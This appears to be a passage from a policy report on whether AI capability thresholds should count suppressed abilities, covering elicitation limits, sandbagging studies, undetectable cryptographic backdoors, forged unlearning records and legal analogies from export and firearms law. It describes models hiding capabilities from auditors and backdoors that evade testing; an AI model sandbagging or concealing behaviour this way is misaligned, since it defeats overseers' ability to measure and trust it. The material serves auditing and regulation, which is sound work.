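$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{tried}}} s(a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{all}}} s(a)$$

Here $s(a)$ is the model's score after attack $a$, $A_{\text{tried}}$ is the set of attacks the tester ran, and $A_{\text{all}}$ is every attack possible within the same budget, including those nobody has invented yet. A new attack can overturn a pass but not a fail. This happened when the Hindi filler text nearly doubled an unlearned model's score after simpler prompts had had little effect.

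Failed attacks are still some evidence that few attacks would work. Suppose a tester picks 30 attacks at random from a large pool and none works. If 10% of the pool worked, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the true share is probably below 10%. But an attacker needs only one working attack, which may come from outside the pool.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the ability, brings it out. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French dictionary. The paper notes that under this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to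 find.

Engineers deal with similar uncertainty by testing structures under heavier loads than they expect in use. Che and colleagues apply this principle to AI, using fine-tuning to estimate what undiscovered prompts might achieve. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted how well the strongest prompt attack would work modestly improved the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. Testing beyond the expected attack still gives only a safety margin of unknown size.

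### Deliberate underperformance

The lower bound is even looser if the model is sandbagging, whether on its own or because its developer designed it to. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer that hides abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors. A developer can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives the examples of shallow unlearning and of training that removes a model's open refusals but leaves it giving worse answers without saying so.

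There is little sign so far that sandbagging has distorted official tests. UK AISI searched data from its past tests of many models and found no evidence of it, though some models had recognised that they were being tested and some had refused in subtle ways. AISI looked only for overt signs, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged carefully. The risk may also grow as models improve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to hit a chosen score on a general-knowledge test, and those with better reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible.

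Forensic psychologists use multiple-choice tests to check whether someone is faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores about as well as chance, while someone who scores well below chance must know the answers to avoid them. On 400 questions with four options, a score below about 21% would be suspicious. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the test detects such models poorly. A score at chance therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

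### What password-locked models showed

To study hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have those abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, even some locked with a different password. When the testers could grade answers but had no good examples, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability.

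Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them closely. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. This concern is already practical, because GPT-6.2 Astra far outscored human experts on SecureBio's virology test. An answer key solves the problem for short questions, but not for long laboratory planning tasks that the model could do better than any expert.

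*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, but that fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered those abilities. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Testers who use reinforcement learning should also fine-tune on worked examples where good ones exist.

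### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing exercise

Recovering a hidden ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding one. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set up a contest to test both. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless they received a password, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead an auditor. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

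In 160 person-hours without permission to train them, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two correctly. They correctly flagged Cedar, but ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking task and became less suspicious of that model.

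| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Varying the prompts | Raised benign models' scores about as much as sandbaggers' |
| Deception probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals) | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak, and reacted to double negatives |
| Training the model not to refuse | Recovered nothing |
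| Training on a different task | Helped with Cedar but not Oak |
| Training on one correct example of the tested task | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but raised some benign models too |

The failure of anti-refusal training matters because many company policies and the EU's code of practice rely on versions of a model that rarely refuse, and such a version can still underperform without refusing.

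Training on one correct example was the best method, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a hidden capability from ordinary improvement. It raised one benign model's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points. When Taylor and colleagues later tried the method on Oak, its hacking score rose by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer of cheating therefore needs more evidence than a jump in the score, but a threshold based on how hard a capability is to recover doesn't require that evidence.

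These results may overstate how well the method works. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that such training may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where perfect answers are hard to demonstrate. The training also requires access that outside testers don't always get.

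### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

Could better methods eventually detect every hidden ability? In theory, no. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. Their more general proof covers an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs:

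1. A dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
2. On inputs without a valid signature, the model behaves exactly as it did before.
3. On inputs with a valid signature, it gives whatever output the key holder chose.
4. To see any difference, the auditor would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

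If forging a signature took 2^128 guesses, an auditor trying a trillion inputs a second would need about 10^19 years, so running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

This proof applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but it doesn't guarantee that the signature check would stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result, in which even an auditor with the weights and the training data can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The trainer uses the normal data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. This stronger result is proven only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, while modern language models have dozens of layers.

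Both proofs assume a dishonest trainer, an auditor with limited computing power, and mathematical problems that are as hard as cryptographers think. Under those assumptions, a regulator who distrusts a developer can't rule out hidden behaviour by questioning the model, however long the test lasts. The proofs don't apply to an honest developer whose unlearning was shallow, because no secret key protects the leftover knowledge and ordinary fine-tuning can bring it back. They also concern a hidden switch in a classifier's output, and neither shows that a large body of skill, such as virology, could stay hidden from an auditor who fine-tunes the model on virology. Fine-tuning doesn't remove every backdoor, though, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

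Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that nobody can cryptographically protect a backdoor that enters a model only through the labels on bad training examples, for instance when an outsider slips them into the data. If ordinary training can teach the model to recognise the secret signal from a set of labelled examples, an auditor with as many examples can run the same training and learn the signal too. Results from experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the auditor must first get labelled examples of the signal, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has none. The proof addresses reconstructing the signal, not detecting whether one exists. The serious case is still a developer who controls the weights or the randomness.

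Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself. The auditor could supply the random numbers used in training and check a mathematical proof that the developer ran the agreed method. Producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The approach also works only if the method is standardised, but frontier developers constantly change their methods and keep them secret.

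### Why the final weights cannot show that data was unlearned

A developer might instead try to prove what the model learned from. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why the finished weights can't settle this. A model learns in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} g(w_t, x_i)$$

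Here $w_t$ is the weights before the step, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $g(w_t, x_i)$ is the change computed from example $x_i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The batch affects the weights only through the average of these changes, and two different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore edit the record of a real training run, replacing every batch that contained a forbidden example with a harmless batch that has nearly the same effect. The developer leaves the weights unchanged, but the record now appears to show that the model never saw the example. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

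Forging is easier with large batches, because their averages vary less. If $\sigma^2$ measures how much the changes vary between examples, the chance that the average of a batch of $b$ examples lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the overall mean is at most $\sigma^2 / (b\varepsilon^2)$, so making the batch ten times as large cuts that limit to a tenth. Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, sampling other batches at random gave substitutes that reproduced the recorded weights to within about 10^-6.

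*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect current forgeries, because the substitute batches don't reproduce the original changes closely enough. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, with defences against two known forging methods. Better forgeries may follow, but for now the attack is harder in practice than in theory.

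This limit matters less for a capability threshold than it seems. It concerns whether a model used certain data, which is the main question in privacy law, while a threshold concerns what the model can do. If harmless documents would have produced the same weights, removing one dangerous document wouldn't have made the model any safer. Thudi and colleagues also replaced single images with batches from the same collection, and didn't show that a developer could replace a whole subject, such as every virology paper, with unrelated text and reach the same weights. Still, their result means that an auditor shouldn't accept the weights, or an unchecked training log, as proof that a developer filtered its data.

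### Evidence from outside the test

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the process. For a filtered model, the useful records are the list of training documents, the filter's code and settings, the documents it removed, and copies of the weights saved during training. These records are most convincing if the developer deposits them, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them, with an outside body as training proceeds. The developer then can't edit them undetected once someone raises a doubt, although it could still have prepared a false record from an earlier, secret run.

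An auditor can check such records by rerunning a sample of the steps. If a developer falsified 1% of the steps, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false step about 95% of the time, and an accurate rerun should expose it. But the same size sample would almost certainly miss the falsification if only one step in 100,000 were false. Spot checks are therefore better at catching a developer who trained on a whole forbidden subject than one who trained on a few forbidden documents.

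Records can show that a developer used a filter but not that the filter works. To test whether it works, an independent team can train two small models, one with the developer's filter and one without, as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models. A good result on small models supports a claim about a large model but can't replace testing the large model.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might one day show directly whether knowledge is present. For now, it is better at giving reason to suspect hidden knowledge than at ruling it out. UK AISI's first results with such methods were very positive, but it revised its view after further experiments, and its probes did worse on models fine-tuned to sandbag. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes behave differently from model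 to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. A probe that finds nothing is especially weak evidence that knowledge is absent, because probes have failed to detect knowledge suppressed by the unlearning method RMU, and fine-tuning can restore that knowledge.

### Retesting and approvals that expire

Regulators need to repeat tests after release because a pass can become outdated, for example if the product changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models on the market respond to 542 hazardous and benign biology prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% at first and about 80% roughly a month later. SecureBio traced both changes mostly to filters around the models. The documents that developers publish at launch can't show such changes.

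These scores measure safeguards, so they can show that a hosted product has become less safe but not that its underlying abilities have grown. The weights of a downloaded model never change by themselves, but a finding about them still goes out of date because attack methods improve, computation gets cheaper, and someone may publish the data that the developer left out.

An approval with an expiry date allows for this. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone finds a method that would overturn a pass. The chance that the pass still holds after $t$ years is

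$$P(t) = 0.8^t$$

which is 51% after three years. If a regulator will accept at most a 10% chance of relying on an outdated pass, it has to retest after about six months. The 20% is invented, and nobody has good data on the real rate. Regulators could start to estimate it by recording how often later tests overturn earlier ones.

Some events should prompt a new test before the date: a published attack that defeats the same kind of unlearning, a new fine-tuning service, a major new tool, or a plan to release the weights. The tester should use the best methods available at the time, since repeating the old test would mostly produce the same result.

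Expiry works best for hosted models, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it fails a retest. Once the weights are released, a failed retest can change only what the developer and the companies hosting the model must do. The test before an open release therefore needs a wider safety margin, to cover attacks that people may invent in the years the weights remain in circulation.

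## How other laws treat disabled functions

Testers can't prove that a capability is permanently gone, so anyone writing a rule has to decide how hard it must be to restore before it counts as absent. Lawmakers have faced the same question with other products that could do more than they currently do. For encryption, the test is how securely the function is locked. For machine guns, it is how much work restoration takes, and for missiles, it is the most the design can achieve.

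### Encryption products that need a key

US export rules for encryption follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the agreed changes into US rules.

Some manufacturers sell equipment with its encryption switched off and unlock it later with a licence key. The rules call this "cryptographic activation". Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, the unlocking mechanism must come from the manufacturer and be "uniquely bound" either to one unit or to one customer with several units. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key based on a serial number can qualify.

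An exporter can work through the main test in six steps, simplified here from the flowchart in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Items Designed to Use Cryptography*:

1. Does the item use or contain cryptography? If not, the encryption controls don't apply.
2. Is it publicly available source code or mass-market software? If so, it generally falls outside the export rules.
3. Does it use cryptography to keep data confidential? Digital signatures and identity checks, for example, don't count.
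4. Is the key longer than 56 bits, or the equivalent for other types of cryptography?
5. Can someone use the encryption without cryptographic activation, or has someone already activated it?
6. Does the item belong to one of the listed types, with no exception that applies? If so, the controls cover it, and the exporter has to find out which licence or licence exception it needs.

Step 5 normally excludes a product that still needs activation, but only if the activation mechanism is secure. Suppose a company ships 1,000 routers with their encryption switched off. If each router needs its own signed key from the company, the encryption controls don't cover a router until someone activates it. If one leaked password unlocks all of them, the controls cover every router from the start, whether or not anyone unlocks it.

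The first version of this exemption, from 2010, had a loophole. It was meant for equipment whose encryption must be activated with something extra, such as a licence key "securely kept and bound to the equipment being activated". But according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), the original definition didn't explicitly exclude certain ways for a manufacturer to get around the controls. An obvious one would be a master key for every unit. BIS tightened the definition in May 2015, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) announced a further clarification. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), the US text has covered encryption that someone can activate "by any means other than secure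 'cryptographic activation'". BIS described this change as editorial, but the new wording makes it clearer that a product is controlled if its encryption can be activated insecurely.

The closest AI equivalent is a hosted model whose developer lifts a safeguard for approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The developer decides who gets the capability and can tie access to one customer. In contrast, anyone can remove refusal training from an open-weight model without a key from the developer. Under the encryption test, such a model would count as capable from its release, as would an unlearned model whose capability can be restored by a short fine-tuning run.

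BIS also controls the "cryptographic activation token", the item that unlocks the disabled function. A similar rule could suit AI models built from detachable parts, such as those of Roland and colleagues. It could treat the core model as lacking virology knowledge but apply the full duties to the virology module, since anyone who has both can combine them.

Two features of the encryption rules would work badly for AI. The first is that each key is tied to a particular unit. A key for one router leaves all other routers locked, but someone who restores a capability in one copy of a model's weights can share the altered copy with everyone. The second is the exemption for publicly available code in step 2. It makes sense for encryption, because controlling exports of code that anyone can already download achieves little. In an AI rule, it would exempt open-weight models, whose safeguards are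 the easiest to remove. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and argues that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. For a capability threshold, the obvious point to intervene is before release.

### Guns that "can be readily restored"

The US National Firearms Act requires owners to register machine guns, which it defines as any weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot, automatically" with one pull of the trigger. The federal firearms agency, ATF, distinguished the three parts of this definition in a ruling on the KG-9 pistol. "Shoots" covers guns that fire automatically now. "Readily restored" covers guns that used to fire automatically but no longer do. "Designed to shoot" covers guns that have never fired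 automatically but would do so after a simple modification.

This division closely matches the AI problem. An unlearned model used to have the capability, like a gun in the second group. A model trained on filtered data never had it, but someone may be able to add it with little effort, like a gun in the third. Because the law covers both groups, a prosecutor doesn't have to show whether a modification revived an old function or created a new one. Establishing that distinction for an AI model takes a control model and a lot of careful testing.

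In *United States of America v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle* (2006), Judge Moore of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set out the factors that courts use to decide what "readily" means. The case concerned a rifle that a dealer had made from cut-up military M-14s. The owner's expert testified that a gunsmith could make it fire automatically in four to six hours to the manufacturer's specifications, or in two to three hours with handmade parts. The court assumed six hours and held that the rifle was a machine gun.

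Moore drew eight factors from earlier cases. Most of them have an obvious equivalent for models:

| Factor | Question about a gun | Equivalent question about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the work take? | How long does the fine-tuning take? |
| Ease | How difficult is it? | Can the attacker run a published script, or must they develop a method? |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill does it need? | How much machine learning and subject knowledge does it need? |
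| Equipment | What tools does it need? | How many chips does it need, and can the attacker rent them? |
| Availability | How easily can someone get missing parts? | How easily can someone get the missing training data? |
| Expense | How much does it cost? | How much do the computation and data cost? |
| Scope | How much of the gun has to change? | How much does the model have to learn or relearn? |
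| Feasibility | Would the work damage the gun or make it malfunction? | Does the model still work well afterwards? |

The last factor would help a developer whose model stops working properly when attacked. The model treated with the unlearning method TAR isn't an example, because TAR damaged its writing before anyone attacked it.

No single factor has a fixed limit. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit counted a rifle that would take eight hours to convert in a properly equipped machine shop. In the later *United States v. Dodson*, the Sixth Circuit upheld a finding that a gun was restorable after the government had restored it in 90 minutes with widely available parts. A federal court in Washington reached the opposite result for guns from a museum collection. Restoring them would have required an expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000 and essential parts that weren't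 available in the United States. The work would have taken four to perhaps more than 30 hours and might have destroyed the guns or injured whoever fired them.

The low end of that estimate is shorter than the time in *Smith*, so time alone can't explain the different results. The museum guns were hard to restore because of the parts, tools and risks involved. An AI rule based only on the price of computation would miss similar differences, such as whether the missing training data is public or has to come from experts.

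In 1994, the appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected ATF's argument that a weapon that had once been a machine gun always remained one. The case concerned a gun whose manufacturer had removed the features that made it automatic. The court later explained that nobody had found that the altered gun was potentially restorable. By the same reasoning, a developer that thoroughly removes a capability should be able to leave the regulated class, even though an earlier version of its model had it.

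The doctrine's main weakness is that its results are hard to predict. ATF itself warns that the case law "is not specific". In the Sixth Circuit case, Judge Griffin read the same testimony as Moore but dissented, arguing that four to six hours of work by an expert gunsmith is not "ready" restoration. Moore replied that the answer depends on the object, so ten hours and $500 might be a ready restoration for a car but not for a skateboard. This reasoning would be a poor guide for AI, because it would make a $50,000 attack look easy on a model that cost $100 million to train and difficult on a small one, although the attacker pays the same amount in both cases. A better test would compare the cost with what likely attackers can afford. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the Sanders and Casar bill would leave courts with the same uncertainty.

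The burden of proof also affected the result. The government needed only probable cause to believe the rifle was a machine gun in order to keep it, and the owner then had to prove otherwise. A developer with private weights and training records has much better evidence than a regulator, so there is a good case for asking the developer to prove that a capability is hard to restore. The case is weaker for a small company that has adapted someone else's model and never saw the original training data.

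#### Restoring one gun and restoring every copy

A gunsmith who restores one rifle has to repeat the work for the next. For an AI model, one person can do the work and give away the result. If $C$ is the cost of restoring a capability and $n$ people use the altered copy, the average cost per user is

$$c = \frac{C}{n}$$

Restoring 1,000 rifles at six hours each would take 6,000 hours. Restoring a capability in one model for $79 and sharing the model among 1,000 people costs about 8 cents per person. Only the person who restores the capability needs the expertise to do so, and the other 999 need only enough skill to run the model. A court that asked how hard the work would be for an ordinary owner would therefore underestimate the danger of an open-weight model. It would be more relevant to ask how hard the work would be for the most capable person willing to publish the result.

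Missing parts are also a less lasting obstacle for AI models than for guns. A rare gun part stays rare after someone uses it, but a training set can be copied for almost nothing. If a laboratory or a criminal group publishes the texts that a developer filtered out, the availability factor immediately changes for every model trained without them.

The cost of restoring an AI model's capabilities also changes faster than the work a gunsmith does to restore a gun. Moore could still treat the eight hours in *Smith* as a useful comparison 33 years later. A cost figure for an AI model might be out of date within a year, because attackers develop better methods and computation gets cheaper.

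### Missiles and the limits of their design

The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports of missiles and drones that can carry heavy weapons a long way. It is an informal standard among a group of countries, not a treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *MTCR Fact Sheet*, 2020). The strictest controls apply to complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km.

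The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines a missile's range as the maximum that its design allows with a full load of fuel, "independently of any external factors such as operational restrictions". Limits from data links or telemetry don't count either. A seller therefore can't avoid the regime's controls by promising that the buyer will only fire the missile over short distances.

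A rough calculation shows how this works. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a rocket that reaches speed $v$ near the ground can travel at most

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1,800 metres per second, the range is about 330 km. If the rocket carries 500 kg, it meets the threshold, even if its owner has orders never to fire it further than 200 km.

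The annex also standardises the conditions. For rockets, officials assume the trajectory that gives the longest range, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. For drones, they assume a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. These assumptions resemble full elicitation of an AI model. An attacker doesn't need the drone back, and someone who fine-tunes a model for a single attack may likewise not care if it becomes worse at everything else. Testers who reject altered models for losing general ability, as *TamperBench* does when the loss exceeds 10%, could therefore overlook an attack that works well enough for this purpose.

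Officials also have to consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range. A missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km may be able to carry 500 kg past the 300 km threshold. In AI testing, a similar question is whether a model that fails a hacking task with a small token limit would succeed with a larger one.

Most safeguards outside the weights resemble operating restrictions, so under the missile approach a classifier or an account check would not lower a model's measured capability. Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, much as a limiter in the guidance computer would change a missile. The seller could call the limiter a design characteristic, but officials looking for the "maximum capability" would probably ignore it. Data filtering is more like building the missile with a smaller fuel tank, which reduces its range.

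The definition is based on the system as designed, so it gives little guidance about a buyer who later fits a bigger tank. It is close to the best-prompting reading of "has the capability", whereas the "readily restored" test is closer to the stated-budget reading because it counts what someone could do with a reasonable amount of work.

Under the annex, a whole system also falls into the strictest category if it includes one of the most sensitive items, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate that item. A chatbot built on a dangerous model usually wouldn't qualify for this exception, because a thief could copy the model's weights without the filters. The developer of a hosted model could reply that outsiders can't separate the model from its filters, but this is true only while the developer's security holds.

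Engineers can calculate a missile's maximum range from its fuel, mass and engines without firing it, but nobody can calculate an AI model's best possible score from its weights. Every test gives only a lower bound. An AI rule that referred only to a model's "maximum capability" would therefore set a standard that nobody could measure, so the rule would also have to name the attacks that testers must try.

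### Chips with reduced performance

US export rules have also dealt with computer chips that a manufacturer deliberately slowed. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which had slower connections but kept most of the processing power. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original test with a simpler one that no longer depended on connection speed and covered both chips.

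The main measure is now total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, the highest processing threshold listed in PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. A second measure, performance density, relates processing performance to the chip's area, which makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling several smaller chips instead of a large one. The rules for supercomputers are also based on capacity rather than actual use. The definition quoted by KPMG refers to "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity", so an owner can't escape it by running the machine slowly.

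Officials looked at what Nvidia's limited chips could still do, which is the useful precedent here. Nvidia had reduced one aspect of the chips' performance, but they remained good enough for training large AI models. Similarly, Moonshot's data filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score, but a regulator can't tell from the size of the drop whether the released model is still dangerous.

Chips are easier to regulate because a manufacturer can usually work out a chip's peak performance from its specifications, and a buyer can't download faster hardware. A chip slowed only by firmware, its built-in software, would be more like a model with refusal training, because someone might find a way to undo the restriction. The performance thresholds alone don't settle whether such a chip should count at its locked or unlocked speed, but the encryption test suggests using the locked speed only if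 the lock is secure.

Fixed thresholds also need regular revision. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications case by case for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000, which is more than four times the 4,800 mark, and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This changed only the licensing policy, so chips above the older thresholds still need a licence.

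A fixed recovery budget for AI would become stricter over time even if nobody revised it. Suppose a rule counts any capability that an attacker can restore for $200 or less, and restoring a particular model costs $1,000 today. If the cost halves every year, it will be $125 after three years, and the rule will cover the model even though its weights haven't changed. Regulators may want this result, since the model has become easier to misuse, but a developer that has already published the weights can't take them back.

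## The case for and against counting suppressed capabilities

A rule that counts suppressed capabilities may cover a model whose developer has already published the weights and can no longer change them, while a rule that ignores these capabilities may miss a dangerous model because its developer trained it to decline harmful requests. Supporters of the three main positions on this question mostly accept the same experiments but disagree about what a threshold should do.

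### Three positions

The strictest position is to count every ability that anyone could bring out of the weights. Safeguards then affect what a developer must do about a dangerous model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous. Government testers come close to this position. The UK's AISI looks for cyberattack skill "with some safety filters disabled", according to its *Incident Report*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hardly anyone defends the strictest position without assuming some limit on the attacker's resources.

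Others would judge the product as deployed, with its refusals and filters running. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, gives a good argument for this. A model's capability limits how much harm it could do, but users get help only if the model answers their requests. Developers can test and improve guardrails between releases, so the article considers them the fairest basis for judging a model. xAI's limit on answered requests was a rule of this kind. But the article also questions whether anyone should release a model with dangerous hidden abilities and weak guardrails.

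Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) takes a related view. It has more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, this would rule out duties based on an ability that nobody has yet misused, although the letter doesn't discuss how to measure capabilities.

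The middle position is to count a capability according to how hard it is to recover and who could do it. The EU's code of practice and Anthropic's 2025 policy both do this when they address what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar for open-weight releases, with tiers of openness that depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". American gun law has long used a comparable test.

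### When safeguards fail

The first argument for counting suppressed capabilities is that safeguards often fail, and some models lack refusals entirely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models, such as those that predict proteins, can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. A rule that measured refusals couldn't be applied to these models. Their developers must rely mostly on outside controls such as monitoring, which they can't enforce once the weights are public.

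Supporters of open weights concede part of this in a letter that Microsoft published, accepting that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse". They reply that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because attackers can breach them. That is true, but it is also a reason to count hidden abilities in closed models.

Judging the product as deployed is still reasonable when deciding what customers of a hosted model may use, because most misuse has to go through that product.

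### What each rule would reward

Developers will respond to whatever a rule measures. Suppose a developer has three ways to deal with a model's dangerous biology knowledge. The prices in this table are invented, and the last column assumes a rule that counts any capability an attacker could recover for $10,000.

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Cost to undo | If everything counts | If only the product counts | If recovery cost decides |
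|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | $5,000 | $20 | Present | Absent | Present |
| Shallow unlearning | $20,000 | $200 | Present | Absent | Present |
| Thorough data filtering | $2 million | $50,000 | Present | Absent | Absent |

If only the capabilities available in the product count, the developer can avoid the duties with $5,000 of cosmetic suppression and has no reason to spend more. If all suppressed capabilities count, the developer gains nothing from filtering, because the model stays regulated anyway. Only the rule based on recovery cost rewards the developer for filtering, which makes misuse much harder.

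AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited data filtering, a form of suppression, to justify publishing weights. But Righetti, Lukosiute and Black's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites an estimate that developers ran biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed doing so. A regulator who accepted filtering at face value would usually be relying on an untested claim.

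Supporters of counting all capabilities can reasonably reply that a rule can exclude safeguards when classifying a model and still credit them later, as the EU's code of practice does. The lost incentive to add safeguards is therefore a serious problem mainly when classification has severe consequences, such as a ban.

A rule based on recovery cost can also distort incentives. A developer might aim for a recovery cost just above $10,000, or strengthen the model only against attacks the regulator is known to use. Regulators could reduce this problem by easing duties in steps as recovery gets harder and by keeping some test attacks secret.

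Some people argue that reviewing open-weight models is pointless because anyone can strip out their safeguards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) replies that developers should add safeguards even if people can remove them, and that people can also remove them from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. The first point is right because even a weak safeguard stops some casual misuse, but it is a reason to require safeguards, not to treat a model that has them as less capable. The comparison with closed models is weaker because a company that hosts a model can screen fine-tuning data and close accounts.

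### Would the rule catch every model?

Someone could train almost any capable language model towards almost any skill with enough examples. A rule that counted every skill an attacker could bring out might therefore cover the whole industry, including models nobody considers dangerous.

Even a generous budget doesn't always have this result, since gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in the worst-case test by Wallace and colleagues, though perhaps by a small margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

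Models have improved a great deal since that test in 2025, and a more capable model usually needs less help to learn a new task, so the same budget would now be enough to convert more models. The rule is partly meant to catch these models, because one that someone can turn into a competent weapons adviser for $500 is dangerous even if ten others are equally easy to convert.

The objection is sound when the fine-tuning data supplies nearly all of the capability. If an old, weak control model reaches the same score for the same price, the danger comes mostly from the data. Restricting one model would then achieve little, and a regulator would do better to restrict the data.

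Recovery cost is also hard to use as a test because it depends on the attacker's skill, some of which AI agents can now supply. Righetti and colleagues tested this on Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to restore part of the filtered ability in one weekend for about $760. An expert had previously needed several weeks, but didn't have some training code that other researchers published later.

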